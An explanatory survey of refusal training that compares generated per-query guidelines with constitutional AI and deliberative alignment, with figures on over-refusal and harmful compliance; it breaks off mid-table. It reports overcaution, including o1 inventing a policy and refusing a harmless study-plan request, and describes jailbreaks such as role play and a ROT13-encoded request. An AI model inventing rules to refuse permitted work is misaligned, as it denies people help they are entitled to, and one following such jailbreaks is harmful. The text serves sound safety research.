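# Training refusal behaviour with generated guidelines, and how this relates to constitutional AI

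## Refusal training and the idea of a generated guideline

A language model is a program that continues text one small piece, or token, at a time. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their developers have trained further to answer requests. Refusal training is the common way to make a model turn down requests for things its developer does not want it to supply, such as instructions for building a bomb. The developer pairs harmful requests with refusals and ordinary requests with helpful answers, then fine-tunes the model, which means continuing its training, on the combined set.

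Researchers have recently tried basing refusal training on short guidelines that a model writes. Each guideline states what to refuse and what to help with, and the developer uses it to produce, select or score the answers the model learns from.

Plain refusal training needs little data. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 800 harmful instructions paired with refusals and 2,500 helpful examples. A larger run used 5,000 harmful instructions and 30,000 helpful examples. Even the smaller set taught the model to refuse plainly worded harmful requests. The difficulties arise with requests that sound more or less harmful than they are.

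### Two errors and how to measure them

A model can fail by giving an unsafe answer to a harmful request or by refusing a request it should have answered, which is called over-refusal. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is an early test for over-refusal, with 250 harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to "kill a Python process" (stop a running program). It also includes 200 unsafe counterparts made by small edits, such as changing the phrase to "kill a person". The test needs both sets because a model could get a perfect score on the harmless questions by complying with everything, or on the unsafe ones by refusing everything, which would make it useless.

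Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, write the two errors as conditional probabilities:

- over-refusal rate = P(refusal | harmless request)
- harmful compliance rate = P(unsafe answer | harmful request)

Where the harmful requests are attacks, worded to get round a model's training, the usual name for the second quantity is attack success rate. Lower is better for both. Al Hasan and Biswas measured them on 21 open-weight models, most of them small and by now old, and the results on one test set, OR-Bench, show how freely the two can vary:

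| Model | Over-refusal rate | Harmful compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |

Airavata refuses four in ten harmless requests and still gives unsafe answers to more than one in ten harmful ones. Across all the models, the correlation between these two rates was −0.032, though 21 data points may be too few to reveal a moderate correlation. The comparison is also between finished models from different makers, so it does not show what happens when a developer trains one model to refuse more. In that case, *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes a familiar trade-off, in which training that raises the refusal rate on harmful requests also tends to raise it on harmless requests that resemble them.

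Evaluators therefore report the two rates side by side or combine them into one score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports them side by side. The model rarely over-refused, but it gave harmless responses slightly less often than its predecessor, mainly on requests about illegal substances. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines the refusal rate on harmful requests with the compliance rate on harmless ones and gives refusals more weight. A plain average is also common, but it can be misleading because a model that refuses everything scores 50%, as does one that refuses nothing. The older test sets have also become less useful, since six models in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) came close to the best possible score on the classic over-refusal suites.

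All these numbers depend on labelling thousands of answers as refusals or not, and as safe or unsafe. Searching for stock phrases does not work. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a phrase detector missed most of the unsafe answers and most of the softer refusals. Researchers instead give the request and the answer to another language model, the judge, which labels the answer. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) counts an answer as fulfilling an unsafe request if it contains substantial content that directly helps with the request, and as a refusal otherwise, whether it opens with an apology or with "Sure". Some researchers prefer a scale. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026), a judge grades answers from 1, a direct answer, to 5, a shutdown that also blocks related safe requests.

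Judges agree more about refusals than about harm. When Al Hasan and Biswas ran two judges over the same answers, the over-refusal rates correlated at 0.990 and the harmful compliance rates at only 0.356. For Llama-3.1-8B, one judge put harmful compliance at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%. The gap was smaller in *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026), where three additional judges agreed with the main ones on 85 to 91% of answers to harmful requests and on 94 to 95% of refusal labels. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges recognise violence better than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. A small difference between two methods in unsafe answers is therefore less reliable than an equal difference in over-refusal. Judges' unreliability about harm also affects training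 when a judge picks the examples.

### How a model learns from answers

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives the model a request $x$ and a target answer $y$, and adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make that answer more probable. It minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

where $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the answer.

Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of answers to the same request, one better and one worse, and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a widely used version. Developers can get these pairs by sampling several answers and scoring them. For example, a baseline in *RUBAS* (2026), a paper on the safety of AI agents, samples 12 answers and pairs the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring.

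In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and a judge or another program gives each one a numerical reward. Training then makes high-reward answers more frequent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a reward that OpenAI used for GPT-5. It multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, each between 0 and 1, so a plainly unsafe answer gets a reward of zero however helpful it is.

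### What a bare refusal leaves out

Suppose the training data pair the request "How do I steal a car?" with a refusal. This example doesn't show which feature of the request made refusal appropriate. The model could learn to refuse any request containing the word "steal", any request about car crime, or only requests for information that somebody could use on a real car. These rules give different results when someone asks about stealing a car in a video game, or when a car owner asks how thieves work. More examples would narrow the choice, but slowly. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) argues that models have to infer the desired behaviour indirectly from large sets of labelled examples, which wastes data and leaves the boundary between refusing and answering in the wrong places.

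Yuan and colleagues give an example from o3, an OpenAI model that had undergone refusal training. Two prompts asked for the same electrical values for igniting a pyrotechnic charge remotely. o3 fully answered the prompt that read like an engineering exercise but refused the one that opened with a blunt "tell me how". Since the information was identical, the wording must have made the difference. Wang, Qin and colleagues likewise conclude that training on direct refusals leads models to rely on superficial shortcuts.

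A guideline can state in one sentence which feature of a request matters. The user's request will arrive without the guideline, so the training example normally omits it too. If the answer in that example is still "I'm sorry, I can't help with that", the example is identical to one from plain refusal training. A guideline can therefore make a difference only by changing the answers. A changed answer might explain the refusal, begin with some reasoning, offer partial help instead of refusing outright, or reach a different decision on a borderline request.

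### The procedure in five steps

Under the policy that Yuan and colleagues describe, a model asked for the most effective strategies of car thieves may give a broad overview of well-known methods but no more.

1. **Take a request.** The collection needs harmful requests and harmless ones that look like them. With harmful requests alone, refusing everything would fit the data perfectly.
2. **Have a model write a guideline.** This model is the generator. For the car thieves it might write: "Describe common methods in general terms, as a police leaflet would. Refuse tools or steps for defeating a particular lock."
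3. **Answer under the guideline.** The responder, meaning the model whose refusals are at issue, receives the guideline together with the request and writes one or more answers. Some projects use a stronger model here.
4. **Keep or score the answer.** A judge compares the answer with the guideline. An overview passes. A list of tools fails, and so does a flat refusal, because the guideline allowed some help.
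5. **Train on the request without the guideline.** The developer pairs the surviving answer with the original request and fine-tunes the responder on the pair.

Context distillation trains a model to give the answers it gave with a text in its prompt, but without that text. The practical reason to do this is to save computation. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) points to the long contexts that result from including a whole policy, and writing a new guideline for every user would take an extra model call each time.

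Nothing in the five steps ensures that the guideline is right. If the generator misreads the request, the responder follows the mistaken guideline, the judge confirms that it did, and the error enters the training data. Some projects therefore check answers against something other than the guideline. *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) starts from examples with known labels and keeps an answer only if it refuses a harmful request or answers a harmless one. This check doesn't assess the quality of a refusal. *SHARD* (Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge to compare each new answer with the model's original answer, and keeps the new one only if it is more helpful. This doesn't show that the answer is safe, which the paper tests separately.

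### How much a guideline covers, and where it enters

The car-thief guideline is a per-query guideline, meaning a model wrote it for one request and it won't be reused. A pattern guideline covers a family of similar requests or attacks. For example, Wang, Zhu and colleagues have a model read a small set of harmful and harmless examples from one collection of jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request, for instance as fiction) and write a single guideline for telling the two apart. Some guidelines are broader still and cover a whole domain. For SHARD, researchers wrote eleven general principles under the supervision of a philosophy professor, and GPT-5.4 turned these into guidelines for five categories of harm, including privacy and property.

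Per-query and domain guidelines can go wrong in different ways. A per-query guideline can fit the details of its request, but the generator may treat two nearly identical requests differently, and ten thousand guidelines are too many for a person to check. Five domain guidelines are few enough to read. A professor of philosophy compared GPT-5.4's versions with another model's, without knowing which was which, and preferred GPT-5.4's. But a mistake in a domain guideline affects every request in its category. The evidence is also uneven, because neither Wang, Zhu and colleagues nor Manoranjan and colleagues train on per-query guidelines. Wang, Qin and colleagues use much the same procedure but wrote their guidelines themselves in advance, rather than generating them. This places their work nearer to constitutional AI, a method that trains a model from one fixed list of principles.

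The guideline can enter training at three points. As a condition, it is in the prompt when the responder writes, so it affects what answers are written. Wang, Zhu and colleagues use it this way, as do Manoranjan and colleagues. As a filter, it is used to select which answers to keep. Wang, Qin and colleagues use their guidelines for both purposes. One judge gives a yes or no on whether the reasoning followed the guidelines, another checks that the answer refuses, and an example has to pass both. Filtering can't add answers, so if the responder never produces a good answer to a request, that request drops out of the training data.

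When a guideline is used as a reward, it sets the standard for scoring answers during reinforcement learning, usually as a rubric, which is a list of criteria. The model then learns from its bad answers as well as its good ones, and it has many chances to find gaps in the criteria. *AMARIS* (2026) describes a rubric for medical questions that gave credit for avoiding dosage changes, recommending a consultation and using safety language, so a model could earn that credit by refusing harmless questions. An earlier blanket penalty on generic refusals had led to overly direct answers to dosing questions that carried real risk.

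## Constitutional AI and deliberative alignment, which train from a fixed text

Constitutional AI trains a model from a short list of written principles instead of human judgements about which answers are harmful. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method, which was developed at Anthropic. The usual method at the time was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. RLHF typically needs tens of thousands of these comparisons, too many for anyone to read through and work out what they collectively train the model to do.

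The researchers also wanted to fix a fault in their earlier assistant, which often refused controversial questions and could remain evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable message. The people labelling its answers had rewarded evasion whenever a request was harmful.

### Critique and revision

The first stage of constitutional AI produces examples for supervised fine-tuning. It starts from a model trained only to be helpful, which will comply with most harmful requests. When a user asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, this model recommended an app. Bai and colleagues then instructed the model to identify what was harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer. Its critique was that the hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be against the law. They next instructed it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and the revised answer advised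 against the hacking and warned of legal trouble. The training example consists of the original request and the revised answer, without the critique or the instructions.

The researchers wrote 16 principles, each made up of a critique instruction and a matching revision instruction. Many were close variants about harm in general, while others dealt with particular kinds of harm. The model critiqued and revised its response to each of 182,831 prompts four times, using a principle drawn at random each time. People had written 42,496 of these prompts and a model had written the rest. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh model on the revisions from all four rounds, mixed with helpful answers to 135,296 ordinary prompts.

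Because the principle is drawn at random, one written for one kind of harm may be applied to a request that involves another. Using more principles made the revisions more varied but not noticeably more harmless. Many of the 16 principles resembled each other, so this result is weak evidence about how much a principle's content matters. Small models wrote more harmless revisions when they wrote a critique first, but large models did about as well when they revised the answer directly.

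### From comparisons to a reward

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model receives the conversation, the two answers labelled A and B, and one principle drawn at random from a second set of 16. One of these principles is to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...". The researchers take the probabilities the feedback model gives to "A" and "B" and rescale them to add up to one, which gives a probability $p$ for A.

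These comparisons train a preference model, which is a language model that gives any answer a single numerical score $r$. A standard way to write its training objective for one pair is

$$L = -p \log \sigma(r_A - r_B) - (1-p)\log \sigma(r_B - r_A)$$

where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. The loss is lowest when $r_A - r_B = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. A confident verdict therefore pushes the two scores far apart, and a hesitant one keeps them close together.

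This helps explain why Bai and colleagues limited $p$ to between 0.4 and 0.6 in some runs. In those runs the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, which pushed $p$ close to 0 or 1. Without the limit, assistants trained on those values gave more extreme responses, and adding it led to better behaviour. The limit keeps the target gap between two scores to at most about 0.4, compared with 4.6 when $p$ is 0.99.

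The preference model learned from 182,831 of these machine-made comparisons about harm and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. Its score then served as the reward in reinforcement learning. The constitution therefore replaced human judgements about harm but not about helpfulness.

Crowdworkers conversed with pairs of models and chose the better response at every turn. The researchers used these choices to rate the models with Elo, the rating system used in chess. After critique and revision alone, the 52-billion-parameter model was less harmful than the helpful-only model, but more harmful than a model trained by RLHF on both helpfulness and harmlessness. After reinforcement learning, it was less harmful than either, and less harmful than the RLHF models at a given level of helpfulness. It was almost never evasive, and usually engaged with a harmful request and explained its objection.

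Part of this advantage may exist because the researchers told the crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses, whereas the RLHF model had learned from older comparisons that rewarded evasion. The helpfulness scores come from ordinary conversations, so they do not give an over-refusal rate.

With too much training, the new model became harsh towards users or added stock reassurance to its answers, such as telling them they were "valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers reworded some principles to discourage accusatory and exaggerated responses, and the behaviour seemed to improve. They judged this informally, by reading samples, but the result suggests that the wording of a principle can change how a model refuses.

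### Many specific principles or one general one

If adding principles makes so little difference to harmlessness, one may be enough. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) compared a constitution that amounted to "do what's best for humanity" with a set of specific principles. The specific set had four principles for each of five traits, including a stated desire for power and a stated desire for self-preservation. The researchers trained one preference model from the general principle and another from the specific ones, then tested both on questions that each had a risky and a harmless answer. One question asked whether the assistant would endorse shaping the political and economic world to serve its own goals.

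The preference model trained on the general principle was slightly worse at favouring the harmless answers on these traits. But it was better at detecting ordinary harmful content than a preference model trained on human feedback about helpfulness and harmlessness. Kundu and colleagues then used it as the reward signal to train an assistant. Crowdworkers found this assistant almost as helpful and harmless as one trained with the earlier constitutional method, and it expressed a desire for power less often.

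Only the crowdworkers' comparison bears directly on refusals, because the other tests concern a model's statements about itself. But two models can be equally harmless on average and still treat particular kinds of request differently. Kundu and colleagues found that detailed constitutions gave them finer control over specific harms. A developer needs that control to train a model that describes car theft in general terms but doesn't explain how to defeat a particular lock.

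They also had a reservation about their own result, because a very short constitution "offloads important normative questions to an opaque AI model". *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which compares AI alignment with the interpretation of law, argues that the model takes the meaning of a phrase like "good for humanity" from its training data. That meaning may favour the outlooks best represented in the data, and the developer may have trouble discovering this before releasing the model.

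A longer list of principles leaves the model less to fill in, but someone has to decide what goes on it. *C3AI* (2025) started with 58 of Anthropic's principles and 300 conversations about harm, used a statistical method to select 15 of the principles, and trained a model on them. Even this shorter list overlaps a good deal, since several principles concern cultural sensitivity and several others express general goodwill towards humanity.

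### Deliberative alignment

In constitutional AI the principles shape the training data, but the trained model never learns from the text of the principles themselves. Deliberative alignment changes this. OpenAI developed it for o1 and later models that reason before answering, which means that they first write out a chain of thought, a working text in which they go through the problem. OpenAI describes a process with these steps:

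1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Take a prompt that belongs to a known safety category. Put the specification for that category in front of it, and have the model write a chain of thought and an answer.
3. Have a judge that can see the specification remove poor examples.
4. Delete the specification and fine-tune the model on the prompt, the chain of thought and the answer.
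5. Continue with reinforcement learning, using a judge with access to the specification to score new answers.

Yuan and colleagues describe how OpenAI adapted the process for GPT-5, and give illicit wrongdoing, erotic content and privacy as example categories. Each specification defines safe and unsafe outputs. The prompt in step 2 also instructs the model to consult the specification before answering.

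The fine-tuning in steps 2 to 4 is a form of context distillation. Write $x$ for the prompt, $s_c$ for the specification of its category, $z$ for the chain of thought and $y$ for the answer. The helpful-only model $P_0$ produces the example, and training then makes the same text probable without the specification:

$$(z, y) \sim P_0(\cdot \mid s_c, x), \qquad L(\theta) = -\log P_\theta(z, y \mid x)$$

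Deliberative alignment differs from plain refusal training in that the model also learns to write a chain of thought. Even when the answer is a bare refusal, the chain of thought refers to the rule and applies it to the request. OpenAI says that constitutional AI, by contrast, uses the text only to produce training labels, so the model doesn't learn the text itself. This slightly overstates the difference, since many of the revised answers in constitutional AI give reasons for objecting, though they contain neither the principle nor the critique.

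In an example from OpenAI, a user wrote a request in ROT13, a simple code that shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and told o1 not to print the decoded message. The user ran a pornographic website and wanted a payment method for it that the police could not trace. The specification was not in the prompt, but o1 decoded the request in its chain of thought and cited the rule it had learned in training against helping people break the law. It reasoned that running such a site might be legal but that the wish to avoid the police suggested wrongdoing, and it refused.

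OpenAI reports that the method generalises strongly to requests unlike those in the training data, and this example suggests a possible reason. Once a model has decoded a message, it can apply the rule it would apply to plain English. The same should hold for a request in a language that was rare in the safety training, if the model understands the language well enough to work out what the user wants.

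In the o1 system card, OpenAI (2024) compared o1 with GPT-4o, an earlier model that does not write a chain of thought before answering. A judge decided whether each answer was unsafe under OpenAI's policy and whether the model had complied with each harmless request.

| Test | Measure | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult harmful requests | Answers that were not unsafe | 71.3% | 92% |
| Toxic conversations from WildChat | Answers that were not unsafe | 94.5% | 98% |
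| XSTest | Harmless requests answered | 92.4% | 94% |
| Requests with text and images | Answers that were not unsafe | 99% | 96% |
| Requests with text and images | Harmless requests answered | 48% | 96% |

On text requests, o1 gave fewer unsafe answers than GPT-4o and over-refused less. On requests with images, it corrected GPT-4o's severe tendency to over-refuse but gave a few more unsafe answers. It also did much better on StrongREJECT, a jailbreak test, when scored only against the most effective tenth of the techniques for each prompt.

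These comparisons do not isolate the effect of deliberative alignment, because the two models also differ in how they reason, and o1 had also gone through OpenAI's earlier kind of refusal training. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, adds that the jailbreaks in these tests were essentially designed against models without the method, so new attacks aimed at the chain of thought might work better. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* attributes the unsafe behaviour that remains after deliberative alignment to the base model, meaning the model before this training.

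A fixed text is relatively easy to amend, because a model writes the training answers and can write new ones under the amended text. OpenAI made such a change for GPT-5. According to Yuan and colleagues, the policy on wrongdoing had depended on whether the user was seeking advice or instructions, and OpenAI changed the test to whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm. The instruction in the prompt also changed, so that GPT-5 could give a limited, high-level answer, while earlier models had to either comply or refuse.

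### The texts in use in 2026

Both companies have since moved towards texts that explain more and leave more to the model's judgement. In January 2026 Anthropic published a long new constitution for Claude, which mostly explains the reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants and contains only a few absolute prohibitions. Experiments can test whether training on reasons helps a model handle new cases.

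OpenAI's public text, the Model Spec, describes how the company wants its models to behave. Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* described an earlier version as a collection of edge cases, such as how to handle a request for something a bit like erotica. In October 2026 the company reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that as models take more consequential actions, they need good judgement in situations their instructions do not explicitly address.

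The new version still contains firm limits. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. A "chain of command" determines which instruction applies when two conflict. The update also adds guidance on using earlier conversations and other context to work out what a person wants, and drops much of the detailed style advice.

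Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version much like the old one in substance. He criticises many of its new examples because their answers are obvious for several reasons at once, so they don't show a model what to do when considerations conflict. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, relays OpenAI's statement that its current models do not yet fully follow the updated Spec and that it is exploring new training methods. The Spec is therefore not a reliable guide to what a current model will refuse.

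### Fixed and generated texts compared

The methods differ most in how they get the text they apply to a request. Constitutional AI draws a principle at random, deliberative alignment looks up the specification for the request's category, and a guideline generator writes a guideline for each request.

| | Constitutional AI (2022) | Deliberative alignment | Per-query guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Researchers at the developer | People at the developer | A model |
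| Moment of writing | Before training | Before training | During data preparation, once the request is known |
| Scope | Harm in general, with some principles for particular areas | One category of request | One request |
| Point of entry | Critique and revision, then comparisons that produce the reward | Prompt, filter and reward | Prompt, filter or reward, depending on the project |
| What the model learns from | Revised answers and a reward | Reasoning about the text, answers and a reward | Answers written or scored under the guideline, sometimes with reasoning |
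| Who can inspect it | Anyone, since the researchers published the principles | The developer's staff; outsiders can read the Model Spec but not the internal policies | The developer, if it keeps the guidelines, though there may be too many to read |

Pattern guidelines fall between the last two columns. A model writes them, but a developer needs the set to be small enough for people to read in full.

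### Who interprets the text

The argument for generating guidelines starts from the fact that every general text leaves some specific cases undecided. "Minimise harm", for example, does not settle whether a model should describe how thieves steal cars. OpenAI's policy on wrongdoing comes much closer, since it allows a broad overview and rules out highly actionable help, but it leaves open whether naming a particular tool is part of an overview. A reader who replied to Mowshowitz's post on deliberative alignment raised harder cases, asking how likely a forbidden outcome must be before the model refuses, and what the model should do when every option breaks a rule.

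Training from a general text always requires interpreting it. In constitutional AI, the feedback model usually does this without writing down its interpretation, so the only record is the probability $p$. A developer who disagrees with the result can see that the model preferred answer A, but not how it interpreted the principle. In deliberative alignment, the interpretation appears in the chain of thought, where people can read it, but the model works it out again for every answer. Rule-based rewards score an answer using a judge's verdicts on fixed statements about it. They leave less to interpret because each statement is narrow.

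A per-query guideline puts the interpretation into a separate text before any answer is written, as in SPRI, a method that writes principles for each query. The developer can then reject a bad interpretation before it produces any training data. If the responder writes several answers to one request, the judge can also hold them all to the same standard. In constitutional AI, by contrast, the verdict on a pair of answers can depend on which principle the program happened to draw.

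The objection is that, unlike the fixed text, the guideline was never approved by anyone with authority. The generator decides how the policy applies to each prompt, and it may decide badly. It might tell the responder to refuse all questions about car theft when the policy allows an overview. It could also write inconsistent guidelines for similar prompts, such as the two about igniting a pyrotechnic charge that o3 treated so differently, allowing the details in one case and forbidding them in the other.

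Mowshowitz makes a related criticism of deliberative alignment. The model's thinking helps to shape the criteria for its training, and a model then judges the outputs without human feedback inside the training loop, so if the starting point is wrong, the process entrenches the mistake and can enlarge it. The criticism applies more strongly when a model also writes the guideline, because in deliberative alignment people still write the specification.

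Models can also invent rules, even when the developer has given them real ones. OpenAI used GPT-4o to look for deception in 102,443 chains of thought from o1-preview and o1, and GPT-4o flagged 180. In 91 of these, the reasoning model had made up a policy and withheld information because of it. For example, one user wanted help with a study plan for an application to a Chinese university. The model reasoned that universities warn applicants against using AI to cheat, concluded that the request was not allowed, and refused. These 91 cases are less than one in a thousand of the chains examined, and the figure is rough because OpenAI used synthetic prompts and had checked GPT-4o's flagging on only a small set of examples. But a rule that a generator invented this way could end up in the training data.

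The same case also supports the reply to the objection. OpenAI could find the invented policy because the model had written it down. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) treats this kind of legibility as a main attraction of a constitution, since people can inspect and understand the principles a model is supposed to follow. Written guidelines are legible in the same way, and a developer can tie each one to the fixed text by putting the relevant policy in the generator's prompt and having the generator cite the clause it is applying. A judge can then compare the guideline with that clause. To test for consistency, the developer can reword a request several times and check whether the guidelines still agree.

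The strength of this reply depends partly on how many guidelines there are to check. Sixteen principles fit on a page or two. If Bai and colleagues had generated a guideline for each of their 182,831 prompts, reading them at one a minute would have taken about 3,000 hours. People could realistically check only a sample and would have to leave the rest to a judge, which would also be interpreting the policy. The judge's task may be easier than the generator's, since it compares a specific text with a specific clause, but the judge can also make mistakes.

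A readable text may also have little to do with the answer that follows it. In one example from Bai and colleagues, a user asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. By the third revision, the model condemned theft and suggested food banks. The fourth critique was that talk of illegality might be too intense for young children, although the conversation had not mentioned children. The next revision was still harmless. More generally, critiques were often inaccurate, but the revisions usually removed most of the harm, so reading only the critiques would have given a poor idea of the training data. A developer who uses generated guidelines therefore has to check the answers as well as the guidelines.

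The argument for generating guidelines is therefore stronger when they apply a policy than when they replace one. The generator can fill in details the policy leaves open, such as how much information about car theft counts as an overview, but it should not be able to overrule the policy. The judge needs both texts, because a judge given only the guideline will approve an answer that follows the guideline but breaks the policy.

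## Writing a guideline for each query

Suppose a developer's policy lets a model explain chemical hazards but not help anyone produce a toxic gas, and a user asks which household cleaners must not be mixed. The policy doesn't mention cleaning products, so the generator has to work out how it applies.

### One question and two guidelines

A poor guideline might read, "This question concerns chemicals that release poisonous gas when combined. Do not name any such combination. Decline politely and suggest asking a professional." A responder following it will write something like, "I'm sorry, but I can't provide information about dangerous chemical combinations. Please consult a qualified professional," and the user still won't know which chemicals to keep apart.

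A better guideline would be: "The user wants to avoid an accident. Name the common products to keep apart, say what gas they give off, and explain what to do after breathing it. Leave out quantities and anything that would help someone produce the gas on purpose." The responder can then answer: "Never mix bleach with cleaners that contain ammonia, or with acids such as vinegar and many descalers. Bleach and ammonia release chloramine fumes, and bleach and acids release chlorine gas. If you have mixed them by accident, leave the room for fresh air, and call for medical help if you have trouble breathing."

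Under the poor guideline, the topic itself is the reason to refuse. The better one distinguishes a warning from instructions for making the gas, so it also applies to a harmful request about the same products. If someone asks how to fill a room with the gas, the responder can refuse to give a method and still warn of the danger.

Checking the flat refusal against a known label would keep it out of the training data, but the generator would have to try again before the model could learn a useful answer.

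A guideline can also be too permissive. *Ensuring Safe and High-Quality Outputs* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a user tells a model that it is a hired programmer and asks for code to get the account details on a computer. Without guidelines, the model refused. When it was given three guidelines that called for positive, helpful answers and listed code among the things it could write, it agreed to help and asked which programming language to use. This is only one example, but it shows that bad guidelines can lead a model to help with a request it would otherwise refuse.

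### A library of guidelines and a model trained from it

Luo and colleagues built Guide-Align, a system that writes guidelines for a large collection of inputs in advance and looks up suitable ones when a new input arrives. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model with safety training, generates the guidelines. It first analyses whether an input contains unsafe content or might lead an assistant to give a bad answer, and ends the analysis with "yes" or "no". If the result is "yes", it writes guidelines for a safe answer with the analysis still in the prompt; otherwise, it writes guidelines for a good answer with the analysis left out of the prompt.

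The risk check flags many messages. One of the 13 worked examples in its prompt flags a message from someone who twisted a knee while skiing. The guidelines for that message recommend empathy, general advice on minor injuries and a visit to a doctor, so a flag doesn't have to lead to a refusal. The check would probably flag the question about household cleaners too, and whether the user got an answer would then depend on the guidelines.

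Including the risk analysis changes what the generator writes. For a test input asking which words to avoid so as not to cause racial discrimination, the generator added a rule about monitoring for misuse only when the analysis was included. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, but the question is harmless and a rule about misuse could make the answer worse.

The generator usually wrote five to seven guidelines for each input, producing 767,207 guidelines for 153,413 inputs, about two thirds of which concerned safety. Removing near-duplicates left a library of about 33,000. There was so much repetition partly because the generator was instructed to write general guidelines that would suit similar inputs, and not to address the specific one. For example, one user had lost a job, a home and a partner and asked how to turn things around by committing a crime. The guidelines, which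 would fit thousands of other requests, were to discourage crime, suggest positive solutions, avoid enabling criminal behaviour and point to sources of help.

A small retrieval model, trained on 624,672 pairs of inputs and guidelines, matches new inputs to the library. It fetches 20 guidelines, a program removes those that overlap, and the top six go into the responder's prompt. Luo and colleagues tested the retrieval on Do-Not-Answer, a set of 939 prompts that a responsible model should decline. The first three results included at least one safety guideline for 94.7% of the prompts. When they asked Vicuna, a chat model without safety training, whether each prompt was harmful, it recognised only 39.0%, or 42.4% after seeing five examples. The set contains no harmless prompts, so the test doesn't measure how often the retrieval model fetches safety guidelines for questions that don't need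 them.

Guide-Align has an optional last stage, which is the nearest early case of training a model from guidelines matched to each input. Luo and colleagues took about 28,000 instructions from an existing dataset and retrieved guidelines for each one. Vicuna wrote the answers under those guidelines, with two worked examples to help it follow them. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on the instructions and answers, and called the resulting model Labrador. It receives no guidelines when it answers. A trained classifier judged the answers to Do-Not-Answer:

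| Model | Harmless answers without guidelines | Harmless answers with retrieved guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 94.4% | 97.9% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| GPT-4 | 97.6% | 99.7% |
| Labrador | 98.1% | Not tested |

Labrador, which was trained on answers generated by Vicuna, did about as well without guidelines as Vicuna did with them. Luo and colleagues say that Labrador outperforms GPT-3.5-turbo and surpasses GPT-4 in alignment. On this test it scored slightly below GPT-3.5-turbo, and its lead over GPT-4 was about five answers out of 939. The evidence that it beats GPT-3.5-turbo comes from a different test, in which GPT-4 compared pairs of answers and rated Labrador's better 153 times and GPT-3.5-turbo's better 40 times.

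It is hard to say how much the guidelines contributed, because Luo and colleagues did not train a second Llama-2-13B on answers that Vicuna wrote to the same instructions without guidelines. They did compare 1,000 of the training answers with answers from Self-Align, a method that guides a base model with 16 hand-written rules. GPT-4 preferred the Guide-Align answers by a margin of 24.8%, but different models wrote the two sets.

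Labrador also did well on 80 general questions, but Luo and colleagues did not measure how often it refused harmless questions that sound dangerous. Vicuna followed retrieved guidelines that had been written for other, similar inputs, so the result is more relevant to training from a well-indexed library than to training from a fresh guideline for every query.

### Training a model to write the guidelines

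GPT-3.5-turbo wrote Guide-Align's guidelines from worked examples alone. In *Look Before You Leap*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) instead fine-tuned a model, GuidelineLLM, to generate guidelines. It identifies the risks in a query and turns them into advice, which goes into the responding model's prompt. The responding model gets no extra training.

The researchers first had GPT-3.5-turbo write jailbreaks using seven known techniques, such as role play and requests to continue a text. It also wrote guidelines for these jailbreaks and for ordinary queries. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the guidelines, and fine-tuned a second model on the jailbreaks so that this model could invent new ones. In each later round, they kept the new jailbreaks that obtained harmful answers and had the generator write guidelines for them. They added an equal number of ordinary queries with guidelines,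 keeping only those where the responder had followed the guideline and still given a helpful answer. This filter would remove the poor guideline for household cleaners, because it leads to a refusal.

They measured attack success on five sets of jailbreaks and false refusals on ordinary queries:

| Responder | Attack success, no guidelines | Attack success, with guidelines | False refusals, no guidelines | False refusals, with guidelines |
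|---|---|---|---|---|
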